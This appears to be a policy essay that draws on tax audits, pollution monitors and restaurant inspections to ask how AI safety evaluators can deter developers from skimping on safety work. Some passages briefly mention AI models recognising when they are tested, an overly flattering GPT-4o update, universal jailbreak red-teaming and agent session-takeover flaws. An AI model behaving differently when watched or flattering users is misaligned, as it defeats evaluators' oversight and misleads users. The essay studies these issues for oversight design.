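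The audited Italians later reported about €2,500 more a year, or 8.4%. The increase was about €2,100 in the first year, €4,000 in the second and €3,300 in the third. It was probably lower in the first year because that tax year was often partly or completely over before the audit. The estimate for the fourth and fifth years was only €1,400, but it is based on so few people that it could easily be wrong.

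As in Minnesota, the effect was weaker among people with high incomes, and the top tenth reported about €15,200 less after an audit. Some of this may be unrelated to audits, because people's incomes tend to fall after an unusually good year and rise after a very bad one.

An American study of ordinary audits found a shorter-lived effect. Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019), in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?*, compared 2,453 self-employed people audited over their 2007 returns with similar people whom the IRS had not audited. One year after the audit, the audited group reported 12% to 16% more income than the comparison group, depending on the matching method, but there was no detectable difference after three years.

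Even a three-year effect would be long in AI, where a developer may release several models a year. If a test made a developer in the invented example more careful with its next four releases, six well-spread tests a year could influence all 24 of the year's releases. But a self-employed plumber files much the same tax return every year and remembers the last audit, while a developer's staff, methods and competitors can change between models. We can't learn from the tax studies whether a test would still influence a developer after those changes.

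### Is an audit better than a letter?

Audits are expensive, so the Norwegian Tax Administration compared them with a cheaper method. It used a computer model to select about 15,000 people whose 2017 returns were especially likely to contain unjustified deductions, and randomly divided them into three equal groups. *Comparing compliance effects and costs of hard and soft tax enforcement* (Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues, 2024) followed them into the next tax year.

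The tax administration audited one group's deductions from the office, without a visit. The second group got a letter that asked them to recheck their deductions and mentioned that six in ten people in their situation made mistakes. The letter contained no explicit threat. The third group got only the usual computerised checks.

Auditors corrected the deductions of 65% of the people in the audit group. In the letter group, 11% reopened their returns and reduced their claims. If mistakes were equally common in both groups, only about one in six people who had made one responded to the letter.

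| Average per person, in Norwegian kroner | Audit | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the tax administration | 1,625 | 266 |
| Reduction in deductions for 2017 | 29,538 | 3,584 |
| Reduction in deductions claimed for 2018 | 10,128 | 3,900 |
| Extra tax over both years | 9,123 | 1,721 |

An audit cost about six times as much as a letter and brought in about five times as much tax. Letters therefore raised slightly more per krone spent, but after costs an audit left the government with about 7,500 kroner and a letter with 1,455. Letters suit an authority that is short of money, while audits suit one that has few taxpayers to contact. Evaluators of frontier AI have very few developers to contact, which favours the more thorough method if they can find the staff.

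Most of an audit's effect came from auditors striking out deductions themselves, so the letter compares better with an audit if we count only the next year's behaviour. By that measure, the letter's effect was more than a third of the audit's. Auditors could correct a return without the taxpayer's cooperation, whereas a British evaluator that finds a fault has to persuade the developer to repair it.

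In the group that got neither an audit nor a letter, average self-reported deductions fell from about 68,000 kroner to 35,000 in a single year, simply because the computer had picked people with unusually large claims. Without that group, the researchers could have mistaken the whole fall for an effect of enforcement. The Italian and American studies of ordinary audits reduce this problem by comparing similar people, but they can't remove it as reliably as a lottery does. AI evaluators will face the same problem if they test the models that worry them most and later find that the developers' next models look safer.

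### When an audit finds nothing

In laboratory experiments on tax, people often report less income just after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after the belief that a second bomb won't fall in the crater left by the first. Participants seem to underestimate the chance of two audits in a row. They may also want to win back the money the audit cost them.

Such a fall in compliance is less common outside the laboratory, perhaps because real audits teach people something. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, note that in the basic economic model taxpayers already know the audit rate and the penalty, so an audit gives them no reason to change. Real taxpayers have to guess, and an audit may convince them that the authority is watching, but it also shows them how much the auditor notices. In a laboratory experiment, Kasper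 and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, varied how much undeclared income the audits detected. Audits that found most of it made people more honest afterwards, while ineffective audits made them less honest.

Real tax returns show a similar split. Self-employed Americans who owed more tax after an IRS audit reported 64% more income one year later than similar people who had not been audited, and 44% more after three years, according to a 2019 study by Beer, Kasper and colleagues. Those whose audits led to no extra tax reported 15% less income after one year and 21% less after three. The average effect of American audits was modest because these declines partly offset the increases.

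Norman Gemmell and Marisa Ratto had found the same pattern in random British audits in 2012. But even when people are chosen for audit at random, the audit results aren't random, and people with clean returns may differ from people with faulty ones in ways that would have affected their later income anyway. The American researchers tried to deal with this by choosing a separate comparison group for each outcome. They still couldn't tell honest taxpayers from those whose cheating the auditor had missed, so the decline could come from cheats who grew bolder, honest people who resented the audit, or both.

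In Italy, people whose audits ended without a claim reported €89 less on average afterwards, a difference well within the range of chance. People reported about €1,900 more after an audit that led to a small claim and €3,600 more after one that led to a large claim. The audits without a claim were unusual because the tax agency had first demanded more money, then withdrawn the demand as mistaken. Mazzolini and colleagues suggest that these audits made people think another audit was more likely but gave them less respect for the auditors' ability to find anything, and that the two effects cancelled out.

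The two studies therefore differ on whether a clean audit reduces compliance, but neither found that it increased compliance. An audit that does find a fault can improve compliance. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* reports that Norwegians found at fault in random audits complied better for the next six years, even though they paid no penalty.

Much of this improvement may come from people who had made honest mistakes. In *Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions*, Christiansen (2024) studied more than 17,000 random audits of self-employed taxpayers, in which auditors also judged whether each person was willing to comply. Over the five years after an audit, people who had misunderstood the rules or been careless paid extra tax equal to 340% of what the audit itself had uncovered. Those who had cheated on purpose did not change. If AI developers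 are similar, a test will help most when a developer wanted to be careful but didn't know how, and least when it deliberately skimped to launch sooner.

### What a shallow test teaches a developer

The depth of an audit also matters. In the 1990s the IRS did more than 80% of its audits of individuals in person. By 2023 it did about 85% by mail. A mail audit cost $564 on average, compared with $6,418 for one in person, and covered fewer questions. Most people who have had a mail audit say in surveys that they have never been audited, and about 40% don't reply to the IRS's letters.

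Beer, Erard and colleagues compared in-person and postal audits among about 380,000 self-employed people, using tax returns for 2014. When an in-person audit began before the next year's return was due, people reported 42% more tax over the following two years. After early postal audits, reported tax fell by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second.

Shallow audits did not always backfire. Postal audits that began later, after people had filed their next return, raised reported tax by 26%. The researchers could not explain why early and late postal audits had different effects. The two often dealt with different issues, but that did not account for the difference. We can say only that the thorough audits, unlike the postal ones, worked whenever they began.

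In the invented example, a weak test could reduce deterrence. Suppose the evaluator tests half of all releases, and a developer who doesn't know how good the tests are thinks *d* is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.2. The average is 0.4, so the developer's expected loss from skimping equals its $20 million gain.

Suppose the developer skimps on one release anyway, because a team is late, and the evaluator tests the model and clears it. A good test would have missed the problem 40% of the time and a poor one 80% of the time. The developer should now think the tests are twice as likely to be poor as good, which lowers its estimate of *d* to about 0.33. Its expected loss from skimping again falls to about $17 million. To restore deterrence, the evaluator would have to test 60% of releases, or about fifteen a year instead of twelve. The drop in deterrence would be offset only if the developer also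 came to expect more tests.

A developer that did all its safety work learns less from passing than one that skipped some, because there was no shortfall for the testers to miss. But it may still notice that the testers never looked at the most expensive part of that work, and wonder whether to pay for it next time.

This gives an evaluator a reason to choose thorough tests over thin ones when both do equally well under the compliance rule, as six thorough tests and twelve thin ones do if each thin test is half as likely to catch skimping. If every developer skimped, either programme would catch between two and three of them a year on average. But the thorough tests would clear about four skimped models and the thin ones about ten, and each of those ten developers would have learned that it could skimp and still pass.

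## Does the threat of scrutiny work when real scrutiny is rare?

The compliance rule uses the actual audit probability, *a*, but firms act on the probability they believe. The two can differ widely because most tax authorities don't publish their audit rates and most firms are rarely audited. If firms overestimate the risk, a small authority gets more compliance than its actual audit rate would produce, and it gets less if they underestimate the risk.

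### Letters to 20,000 Uruguayan firms

In August 2015 Uruguay's tax authority sent certified letters to small and medium-sized firms, and 20,440 of the letters arrived. Bérgolo and colleagues designed the letters and then tracked how much value added tax (VAT) the firms paid. The firms kept their VAT invoices on paper, so the authority could check them only by audit.

The control group got a standard letter that already mentioned the authority's power to inspect, according to the appendix by Bérgolo and colleagues. Most of the other firms got the same letter with an extra paragraph in bold. It gave the chance that the authority would audit that year's return at some point in the next three years, and the penalty for evasion. The researchers calculated both numbers from random samples of fifty similar firms, so the numbers were based on real data but varied by chance. Audit probabilities ranged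 from 2% to 25%, and penalties from 15% to 68% of the tax evaded. Two smaller groups each got a different extra paragraph. One group read that evading taxes doubled a firm's chance of an audit, and the other read about the schools and patrol cars that the country could afford if people evaded less.

Over the next year, firms that had read the audit numbers paid 7.0% more VAT than the control group. The warning about doubled audit chances raised payments by 7.1%, and the paragraph about public services raised them by 5.1%. In the second year, the effects of both audit messages fell by about half, and that of the public services message disappeared. Bérgolo and colleagues equate the 7% increase with a 27% cut in evasion, based on an estimate that Uruguayan firms evaded 26% of the VAT they owed. The cut is closer to a fifth, because the 7% is a percentage of the tax firms were already paying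 rather than the full amount they owed.

In a survey nine months after the letters, firms that had read nothing specific about audits put the chance of an audit within three years at 40.7% on average, when the true figure was 11.7%. They knew the penalty almost exactly. Firms that had been sent the audit numbers put the chance at 35.2%. The letter had lowered their estimate of the risk, which in the basic economic model should have led them to pay less tax, but they paid more. The survey covered only about 500 firms, and four in ten of those in the comparison group answered exactly 50%, which can mean "I don't know". Without those answers, the average was still 34%.

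The audit probability stated in the letter made no difference either. In Bérgolo and colleagues' preferred version of the model, each extra percentage point should have raised VAT payments by about 4.5%. They found no increase, and their data rule out one above about 0.4%. The model's prediction would be too high even if firms raised their own estimate of the audit probability by only a tenth of a point for each point in the letter. Higher penalties also had no effect.

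A separate test on about 4,000 high-risk firms was less conclusive. The authority told half the firms that it would audit 25% of their group the following year, told the other half that it would audit 50%, and committed to doing so. Bérgolo and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups. But their estimate implies that firms in the 50% group paid about 5% more, an effect nearly as large as that of mentioning audit numbers at all. The difference could be chance or a real response that the test was too small to confirm.

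### Putting beliefs into the compliance rule

If a firm calculates correctly from a mistaken belief, the rule needs only a small change. Let *â* be the audit probability that the firm believes in. It complies when

*â* × *d* × *S* ≥ *g*.

Uruguayan firms overestimated their risk of being audited by a factor of about three and a half. If developers in the invented example did the same, four tests a year, rather than twelve, would be enough to make them do the safety work, and an evaluator with staff for six tests would have capacity to spare. Publishing the true rate, *a*, would then be a mistake, because a developer that learned it was 0.25 would go back to skimping.

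But exaggerated beliefs can't fully explain why Uruguayan firms paid. With a 40.7% chance of an audit and a 30.5% penalty, hiding a dollar of tax would cost 53 cents on average, even if auditors found everything. By their own estimates, most firms would have gained by evading far more than they did.

Bérgolo and colleagues suggest that audits deter people partly through fear. Psychologists have found that people who are afraid of something react to the thought of it and pay little attention to how likely it is, which they call probability neglect. If developers behaved this way, the threshold of twelve tests would no longer matter. Going from six tests to twelve and announcing it would deter them only a little more, while an occasional reminder that testers exist would deter them a good deal more.

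Other tax experiments give some support to this. Bérgolo and colleagues cite a study of a German church tax in which letters giving audit probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50% had much the same effect. They also calculate that Danes who were certain they would be audited reported only 0.025% more income than those who expected a 50% chance of an audit. However, employers had already reported most of that income, so the Danes had little room to change what they declared.

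### Stated and unstated odds in Bulgaria

An experiment in Bulgaria points the other way, though less firmly than the researchers conclude. Many Bulgarian employers pay part of their workers' wages in undeclared cash, which saves both sides payroll tax. In July 2017 the tax authority emailed thousands of small and medium-sized firms that it had randomly picked them for a special investigation and would audit 1%, 10%, 40% or 60% of their group in the coming months. It told another group only that an audit was possible. *How to Improve Small Firms' Payroll Tax Compliance?* (Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz, 2024) compared the wages that these firms declared with those declared by firms that had received a neutral email.

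| Stated chance of an audit | Firms | Rise in declared wages over 4 months | Over 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,908 | 2.4% | 1.5%* |
| 10% | 2,810 | 2.0%* | 1.9%* |
| 40% | 1,124 | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| 60% | 650 | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Not stated | 2,757 | 3.3% | 2.4%* |

*\* Not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.*

The two high probabilities had about twice the effect of the two low ones, and the effect lasted longer. The audits themselves didn't cause it, since the results were much the same when Doerrenberg and colleagues left out every month after a firm's audit. They conclude that firms pay attention to the odds, mainly because firms facing a 60% chance of an audit declared more than firms given no number. But that difference is only weakly significant when measured in money, and not significant in percentages. The differences among the four stated probabilities could also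 be due to chance.

Firms' response to the 1% email is harder to explain as a calculation of risk. The authority normally checked about 6% of such firms a year, and firms in a separate survey put their chance of some kind of inspection at 47%. An email stating a 1% chance should have reassured firms, yet declared wages rose. Some firms may have thought the special investigation added to their ordinary risk. Or any sign of the authority's interest may have been enough, since emails that only appealed to civic duty raised declared wages by about 3%, as much as the audit emails did on average.

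Together, the two experiments suggest that mentioning audits gets firms' attention whatever the odds of an audit, and that high odds may hold their attention for longer. Uruguayan firms in the main experiment read audit probabilities of at most 25%, so that experiment could not have detected a response that begins at 40%.

### How far one penalty travels

An authority can also remind firms that it exists by publicising the violations it finds. Bérgolo and colleagues note that American tax enforcers issue unusually many press releases about convictions in the weeks before tax returns are due.

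The best evidence on publicity comes from workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American safety regulator, and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year. In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade journals whenever an inspection led to penalties above an unannounced cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, so comparing what happened around each comes close to an experiment.

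An early draft of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) found that an OSHA press release about one workplace led to 73% fewer violations, and fewer serious accidents, at others in the same sector within five kilometres. The published version (Johnson, 2020) estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve as much as a single press release. The draft had put the number at 40 or more, so the figure depends heavily on the method, but even 40 would be a large effect for one press release. Johnson's 2022 talk, also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, reported that the effect reached workplaces up to 50 kilometres away.

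Press releases seem to have worked mainly because employers feared their own workers, who could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions. If the releases had worked by making managers expect more inspections, they should have worked everywhere, but *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports no improvement in areas where unions were weak. In the compliance rule, publicity would then raise *S* and leave *â* unchanged. A published test failure would deter an AI developer in the same way only if somebody could punish the developer for it, for example business customers who could switch to a competitor, or researchers who could leave for one.

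Fines can also deter firms that were not fined. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 American pulp and paper mills that had to report their water pollution every month. After a regulator fined one mill, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% across the state in the following year, and by about 27% in the year after that. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Warnings and formal orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations far less than an extra fine.

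Violations were already rare, at a little over 2% of mills in an average month, so a 64% fall means roughly one mill in a hundred stopped violating. Regulators also did not issue fines at random, so a state that was becoming stricter in other ways might have shown the same pattern. Shimshack and Ward did adjust for inspections, other sanctions and differences between states.

Regulators scrutinized these mills regularly, through monthly reports and roughly annual inspections. But they left most known violations unpunished, so the mills didn't know whether a violation would bring a penalty. A single fine showed every mill in the state that it could. Frontier developers are few and watch one another closely, so they would probably learn as much from a single penalty. The European Commission could impose one, but UK AISI can't fine anyone and could only publish what it found.

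Publicity can improve compliance even without a penalty or an inspection. *Does mandatory labeling of outfall points influence pollution and compliance?* examines an Ohio rule that made plants post visible signs where they discharged wastewater. Violations fell by about a third.

### How long can a small evaluator look bigger than it is?

All these effects shrink with time. The Uruguayan letters lost half their effect in the second year, the Bulgarian emails that stated low odds lost their effect within months, and the effect of a fine on neighbouring mills more than halved after a year. Some firms may have forgotten, and others may have noticed that no auditor came. In Uruguay, firms that had been audited in the previous three years put their chance of another audit at 64%, compared with 38% among the rest, so experience shapes how likely firms think an audit is.

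A small firm that is audited once in a decade or two gets little experience of audits, so its owner can hold a mistaken belief about them for years. AI developers learn much faster because no one can test a model before release unless they hand it over, so they always know whether a test took place.

Suppose a developer in the invented example thinks the evaluator tests either three quarters of all releases or one quarter, and considers both equally likely. Its estimate of the chance that a release will be tested, *â*, is then 0.5, just high enough to make it do the safety work. After one release goes untested, it should lower *â* to 0.375, and after a second, to 0.3. Its expected loss from skimping on safety work is then $12 million, well below the $20 million gain. A developer with six releases a year could reach this point in four months.

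Large companies probably start with better information, too. Firms in the main Uruguayan experiment had about five employees on average, and Bérgolo and colleagues left out larger ones, partly because a letter might never reach the person who decides about taxes. The American public companies that paid more tax when their audit rates rose must have had some idea of those rates, or had advisers who did. In the Bulgarian sample, larger firms responded more strongly to the emails than smaller ones, but "larger" meant more than 30 employees. Nobody has run such an experiment on companies the size of Google. It would be unwise to count on such companies to overestimate their risk by a factor of three and a half, or to fear a letter.

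### What should an AI evaluator publish?

The case for publishing an evaluator's results is stronger than the case for publishing its testing rate, since the OSHA press releases and the fines on paper mills changed the behaviour of firms that had not been penalised themselves. Published results also give customers, employees and lawmakers the information they need to punish a careless developer. The main drawback is that a developer that expects public criticism may stop giving its models to evaluators that depend on its goodwill. UK AISI could do little about this.

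Evaluators also have a serious security reason for secrecy. OSHA could describe a missing guardrail without endangering anyone, but an evaluator that described how it got a chatbot to explain making anthrax would help others do the same, and the trick might work on other companies' models. Criminals could learn which model to use or steal just from the finding that it is good at planning attacks. Developers may also share confidential details only if they trust the evaluator to keep them secret.

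These are good reasons to withhold methods and unrepaired faults, but much weaker reasons to hide that a test took place, whether it found a serious fault and whether the developer fixed it before release. An evaluator could publish those facts after the repair. A list of tested models would also reveal which ones nobody had tested, but yearly totals for each developer would mostly avoid this.

Whether to publish the testing rate depends on how high it is. The Bulgarian emails without a number did at least as well as those that gave odds of 1% or 10%, but apparently less well than those that gave 40% or 60%. An evaluator that tests half of all releases should therefore announce its rate, while one that tests a tenth might prefer not to give a number. Withholding the rate will stop working once developers notice that evaluators publish only high rates, because they will then take silence to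 mean that the rate is low.

Keeping the testing rate secret also hides little from the companies whose behaviour matters most, because each can count how many of its own models the evaluator has asked for. It mostly keeps the rate from newcomers and the public. CAISSI no longer publishes its assessments, for instance, so voters and most members of Congress don't know how often it tests the largest American developers' models, though the developers do. This secrecy makes it harder to hold an evaluator to a promised programme of tests, and easier for the evaluator to drop tests in which it expects to find nothing.

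## What happens when developers know when the test will come?

A developer knows how often evaluators test its models. It also knows when they will do it, because it decides when a model is ready for pre-deployment testing and hands over the version it wants tested.

Even if the invented evaluator had enough staff to test all 24 releases, twice as many as deterrence requires, the threat would cover only the version that a developer hands over. If the developer updates the model a month later and nobody tests the update, *a* is zero for that update, and no sanction can deter skimping on it. The same is true of the months when the developer's own staff use a model before any outsider has seen it.

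How much this matters depends on how far firms change their behaviour when they know nobody is checking. The best evidence comes from studies of air pollution and restaurant kitchens.

### Air monitors that ran one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the amount of small particles in outdoor air, and counties that exceed the limit face expensive rules. Measuring the particles is laborious because technicians have to collect filters and take them to a laboratory, so the EPA let many sites run their monitors only one day in six. This cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The EPA published each year's monitoring dates in advance.

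Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to measure pollution on the other five days. The air around 1,193 such sites was 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Pollution stayed level through the five unmonitored days and dipped on the sixth, when the monitors ran.

The schedule almost certainly caused the gap. There was no such gap around sites that measured every day, or around monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. When a site that monitored one day in six closed, the gap disappeared because pollution on the former monitoring days rose to the level of the other days.

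A gap of 1.6% is small, but the average includes many counties that were in no danger of breaking the limit. The gap was more than 7% where the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap where it had been far below. AI developers may behave similarly, preparing specially for a test only when they think they might fail it.

Pollution could be lower on monitored days without anyone falsifying a measurement. Cities were about 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. Zou also found large differences in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days in places with many wood product factories, which often run below capacity and can shift production from one day to another.

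Two studies disagree about sites that measured pollution one day in three, so we can't tell from them how often a predictable monitor would have to run before polluters stopped working around it. Those sites had almost no gap in Zou's data, which suggests that doubling the frequency from one day in six might be enough. But the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, put the gap at 9% for one-in-three sites in its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). The evaluation covered 2014 to 2020, used different pollution estimates, and reached no conclusion about the one-in-six sites. The EPA disputed the findings without sharing its own analyses, but it had already stopped publishing the schedule in December 2024.

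The watchdog also found that pollution was 4% higher when monitors meant to run every day were off. These shutdowns did not follow a fixed schedule. The local agencies that run the monitors decide when to take them down for maintenance, and the same agencies are held responsible for bad air. The watchdog found no proof of abuse. A developer that chooses when to submit its model for testing has the same kind of discretion.

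### Restaurants with a little warning

Many casinos and hotels in Las Vegas house several restaurants, and health inspectors often check a number of them in one visit. The first restaurant gets no warning, but the others hear that inspectors are there. The working paper *Spoiled food and spoiled surprises* (Makofske, 2021) compares each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its results when it was inspected later. It covers 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants. When inspected first, restaurants got 21% more penalty points and were cited for 31% more critical violations, the kind most likely to make customers ill.

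In absolute terms, that was a little over one extra point on an average of about six. A restaurant keeps its A grade with up to ten points. The difference came mainly from violations that staff could fix in a few minutes, such as by throwing out spoiled food, rather than from those that take longer to fix, such as bad plumbing.

A change in Maricopa County, Arizona, made it possible to study whether kitchens that expect a warning also become more careless between inspections, which the Las Vegas data can't show. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, the county began inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video call at an agreed time. It kept making surprise visits to most other kitchens. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, compared 619 kitchens that switched to video with 13,660 that did not.

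An inspector sees less on a video call, so Makofske first looked at five violations that inspectors test for directly both on video and in person, for instance by having staff put a thermometer in the food. Video inspections found 53% fewer of these violations, and the drop disappeared entirely when surprise visits resumed. The kitchens had apparently been fixing the problems just before the call.

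Inspectors found 41% fewer violations overall by video than they had before the pandemic. But on their first surprise visits afterwards, they found 28% more than before the pandemic, which suggests that the kitchens had let their standards slip while they could count on a warning. Staff shortages may also explain part of the increase, because hospitals and nursing homes had a harder pandemic than most restaurants.

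If AI developers are like these kitchens, advance notice will distort tests most for things a developer can change in a few days, such as the filters that block dangerous questions, and less for slow work such as building a competent safety team. Notice is also less harmful in AI than in food, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will keep refusing them until somebody changes it, while a fridge chilled for an inspection can be warm by the evening. Last-minute safety work is therefore still useful, as long as the developer releases the version that passed.

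### When the tested version is not the one people use

Volkswagen showed how badly a predictable test can fail. American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, using driving patterns they had published. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers wrote software that recognised these patterns and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, beginning with the 2009 models.

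The sanction was enormous, since Volkswagen agreed to settlements worth more than $15 billion on top of the $4.3 billion. But the chance that the standard test would find the problem, *d*, was close to zero, so testing more cars in the same way would have achieved almost nothing. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that the agency added screening for such software to its checks a year later. AI models can sometimes recognise a test by themselves, which could have a similar effect even if the developer is honest.

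A milder case in AI came in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that one of them, Maverick, had reached second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the version people could download. The announcement mentioned this, but LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The released version came 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard.

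That ranking measured popularity rather than safety, and people could try the released model themselves, so they quickly noticed that it differed from the ranked one. After a confidential safety test, only the evaluator and the developer could make that comparison.

An update can make the model in use differ from the one that was tested, even when nobody intends it. Later in April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot overly flattering. The model kept its name, so an evaluator that tested only new models would have missed the update.

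Developers use their models internally before the test. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, by which time its staff were already using it for programming, sales and customer support. A test just before release can't make a developer more careful during this internal use unless the evaluator can review what happened then. Internal use matters more as models do more of the developers' own research and programming.

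### When is it better to announce a test?

The evidence so far favours surprise checks, but they work only if there are enough of them to deter. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, explained this with police on a road. If there are few police and they hide, the risk of a fine is tiny everywhere, so drivers speed everywhere. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down there. With enough police, hiding works better, because the risk is high enough to slow drivers along the whole road.

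Lazear applied the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning hard may give up if the exam could cover anything, so they learn more when they know exactly what it will cover. Stronger students learn more when they know less about what the exam will cover, because they then have a reason to study the whole subject.

In the invented example, six secret tests spread over 24 releases are too few to deter developers from skipping safety work. If the evaluator announces which six releases it will test, developers do the work on those six. With twelve tests, secrecy is better because it makes developers careful with all 24 releases, while an announcement makes them careful with only twelve.

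The evaluator with six tests could do better still by combining the two methods. It could announce that it will test six of a particular group of twelve releases, but keep secret which six. Within the group *a* is 0.5, so developers do the work on all twelve. Police crackdowns follow a similar logic. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) showed that intermittent periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy, and found support for their theory in Belgian traffic data. But a developer can move a launch date more easily than a commuter can avoid a road, so an AI evaluator should announce a group of models rather than a month.

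These advantages depend on every release offering the same gain from skimping. If the gains are spread evenly from zero to $40 million, all three ways of using six tests produce careful work on about six releases. But secret tests then deter skimping only on the releases where developers gain least from it, while announcing the tests lets the evaluator concentrate on the releases where carelessness would do the most harm.

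Evaluators should also treat the subject of a test differently from its questions. A small developer with few safety staff needs to know which dangers to work on first, and an evaluator that can test for only two or three dangers may get more careful work by naming them. The largest developers are more like Lazear's able students, and a broader standard would suit them better. But no developer should see the questions, because a developer that knew them could train a model to answer them well without making the model safer.

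### Hidden questions and matching versions

Hidden questions do not guarantee a good test either. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, a study led from Stanford University, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, investors and the media. The developers could invest in what customers needed or in whatever raised their scores on public tests. The researchers then compared public tests with tests that kept private both their questions and the weight given to each ability.

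Keeping the test private narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden weights rewarded. A secret test can still measure the wrong thing, and outsiders who can't see the questions will find that harder to notice. The simulation measured customer satisfaction rather than safety, and Dave and colleagues offer it as a source of hypotheses, not predictions.

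If evaluators test a model on the developer's own computers, the developer may be able to read the secret questions afterwards, so evaluators need a steady supply of new ones. Secret questions also would not have prevented the Llama 4 confusion, because voters on LMArena were already asking whatever they liked.

A check that the tested and released versions match would have prevented it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes tying every test result to one fixed configuration, identified by a digital fingerprint that changes if anything in the configuration changes. The configuration would include the model and its instructions, tools, memory and computing limits, any of which can affect how safely the model behaves. Such a check needs few staff. But developers change these things constantly, so somebody has to decide which changes are big enough to require a new test.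 If developers decide, they will be tempted to call most changes minor.

### Surprise tests after release

An evaluator can cover updates by testing models already in public use, without announcing the dates. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) found that firms in simulated audits lost the advantage of knowing the schedule when auditors drew the dates at random and kept them private.

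Suppose each of the 24 invented releases gets one major update, and skimping on an update is as profitable as skimping on a release. An evaluator with 24 tests could use them all on releases, but developers would then skimp on every update. If it instead spread surprise tests over all 48 versions, *a* would be 0.5 for each, and developers would do the work on all 48. They would have to finish that work before learning which versions the evaluator had picked. But about half the releases would reach the public without an outside test, along with any faults in them that even careful developers had missed.

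Surprise tests need less cooperation than pre-deployment tests, since an evaluator can reach most released models through an ordinary account. But many developers forbid attempts to get around their safeguards, so the evaluator would want standing permission to test without notice. Such tests also come too late for models with downloadable weights.

deVadoss suggests going further and examining a random sample of a system's real work. The auditor would choose the sample in advance and lock in the choice with cryptography, but reveal it only afterwards. Neither the developer nor the model could then behave better on the tasks that count. So far deVadoss has tried the idea only on synthetic data. Applied to a chatbot, it would mean letting outsiders read users' conversations, which many users would reasonably resent.

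### Evaluators inside the company

Surprise tests of public models and version checks don't cover a model that only the developer's staff can use. To examine such a model, evaluators would have to work inside the company. There they could see it during training, follow what staff use it for, and check directly whether the safety team did its work rather than infer this from the finished product. The developer would always know they were there but would have no unmonitored days to exploit, much like the counties whose air monitors ran daily.

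The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. The SAFE AI Act would bring something similar to AI, but it is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

Placing two evaluators at each of five developers would take up about a third of CAISSI's current staff, and they would need to be skilled enough to understand work that the developers pay millions of dollars for. Evaluators who spend years at one company may also come to see its problems as its managers do, or hope for a job there. Regularly rotating them between companies would help keep them from adopting the managers' view, but it would also make developers more nervous about their secrets.

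UK AISI and CAISI can't place people inside companies without the companies' consent or a new law. They could much more easily repeat a few of their pre-deployment tests on the public version a few weeks after launch and again after major updates. Even a handful of repeats a year would give developers some reason to keep offering the version that passed.

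## How have AI developers responded to outside testing so far?

Developers often fix the faults that outside testers find. Most of the evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. A system card can show what a developer did after a test, but not what it would have done if it had not expected to be tested.

### Faults that testers found and developers fixed

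In two well-documented cases from 2025, outside evaluators tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user. UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in their safeguards against biological misuse. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI responded by changing the products, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session and impersonate the user, and its trial attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but the product was already on sale, so this is not an example of a developer making changes before release.

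OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) describes pre-release changes in more detail. On 3 June, four private organisations began looking for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the automated monitor that screens conversations and immediately see how its filters had classified each attempt, neither of which real attackers can see. OpenAI kept adjusting the safeguards as the reports came in, and states that it dealt with every finding before launch.

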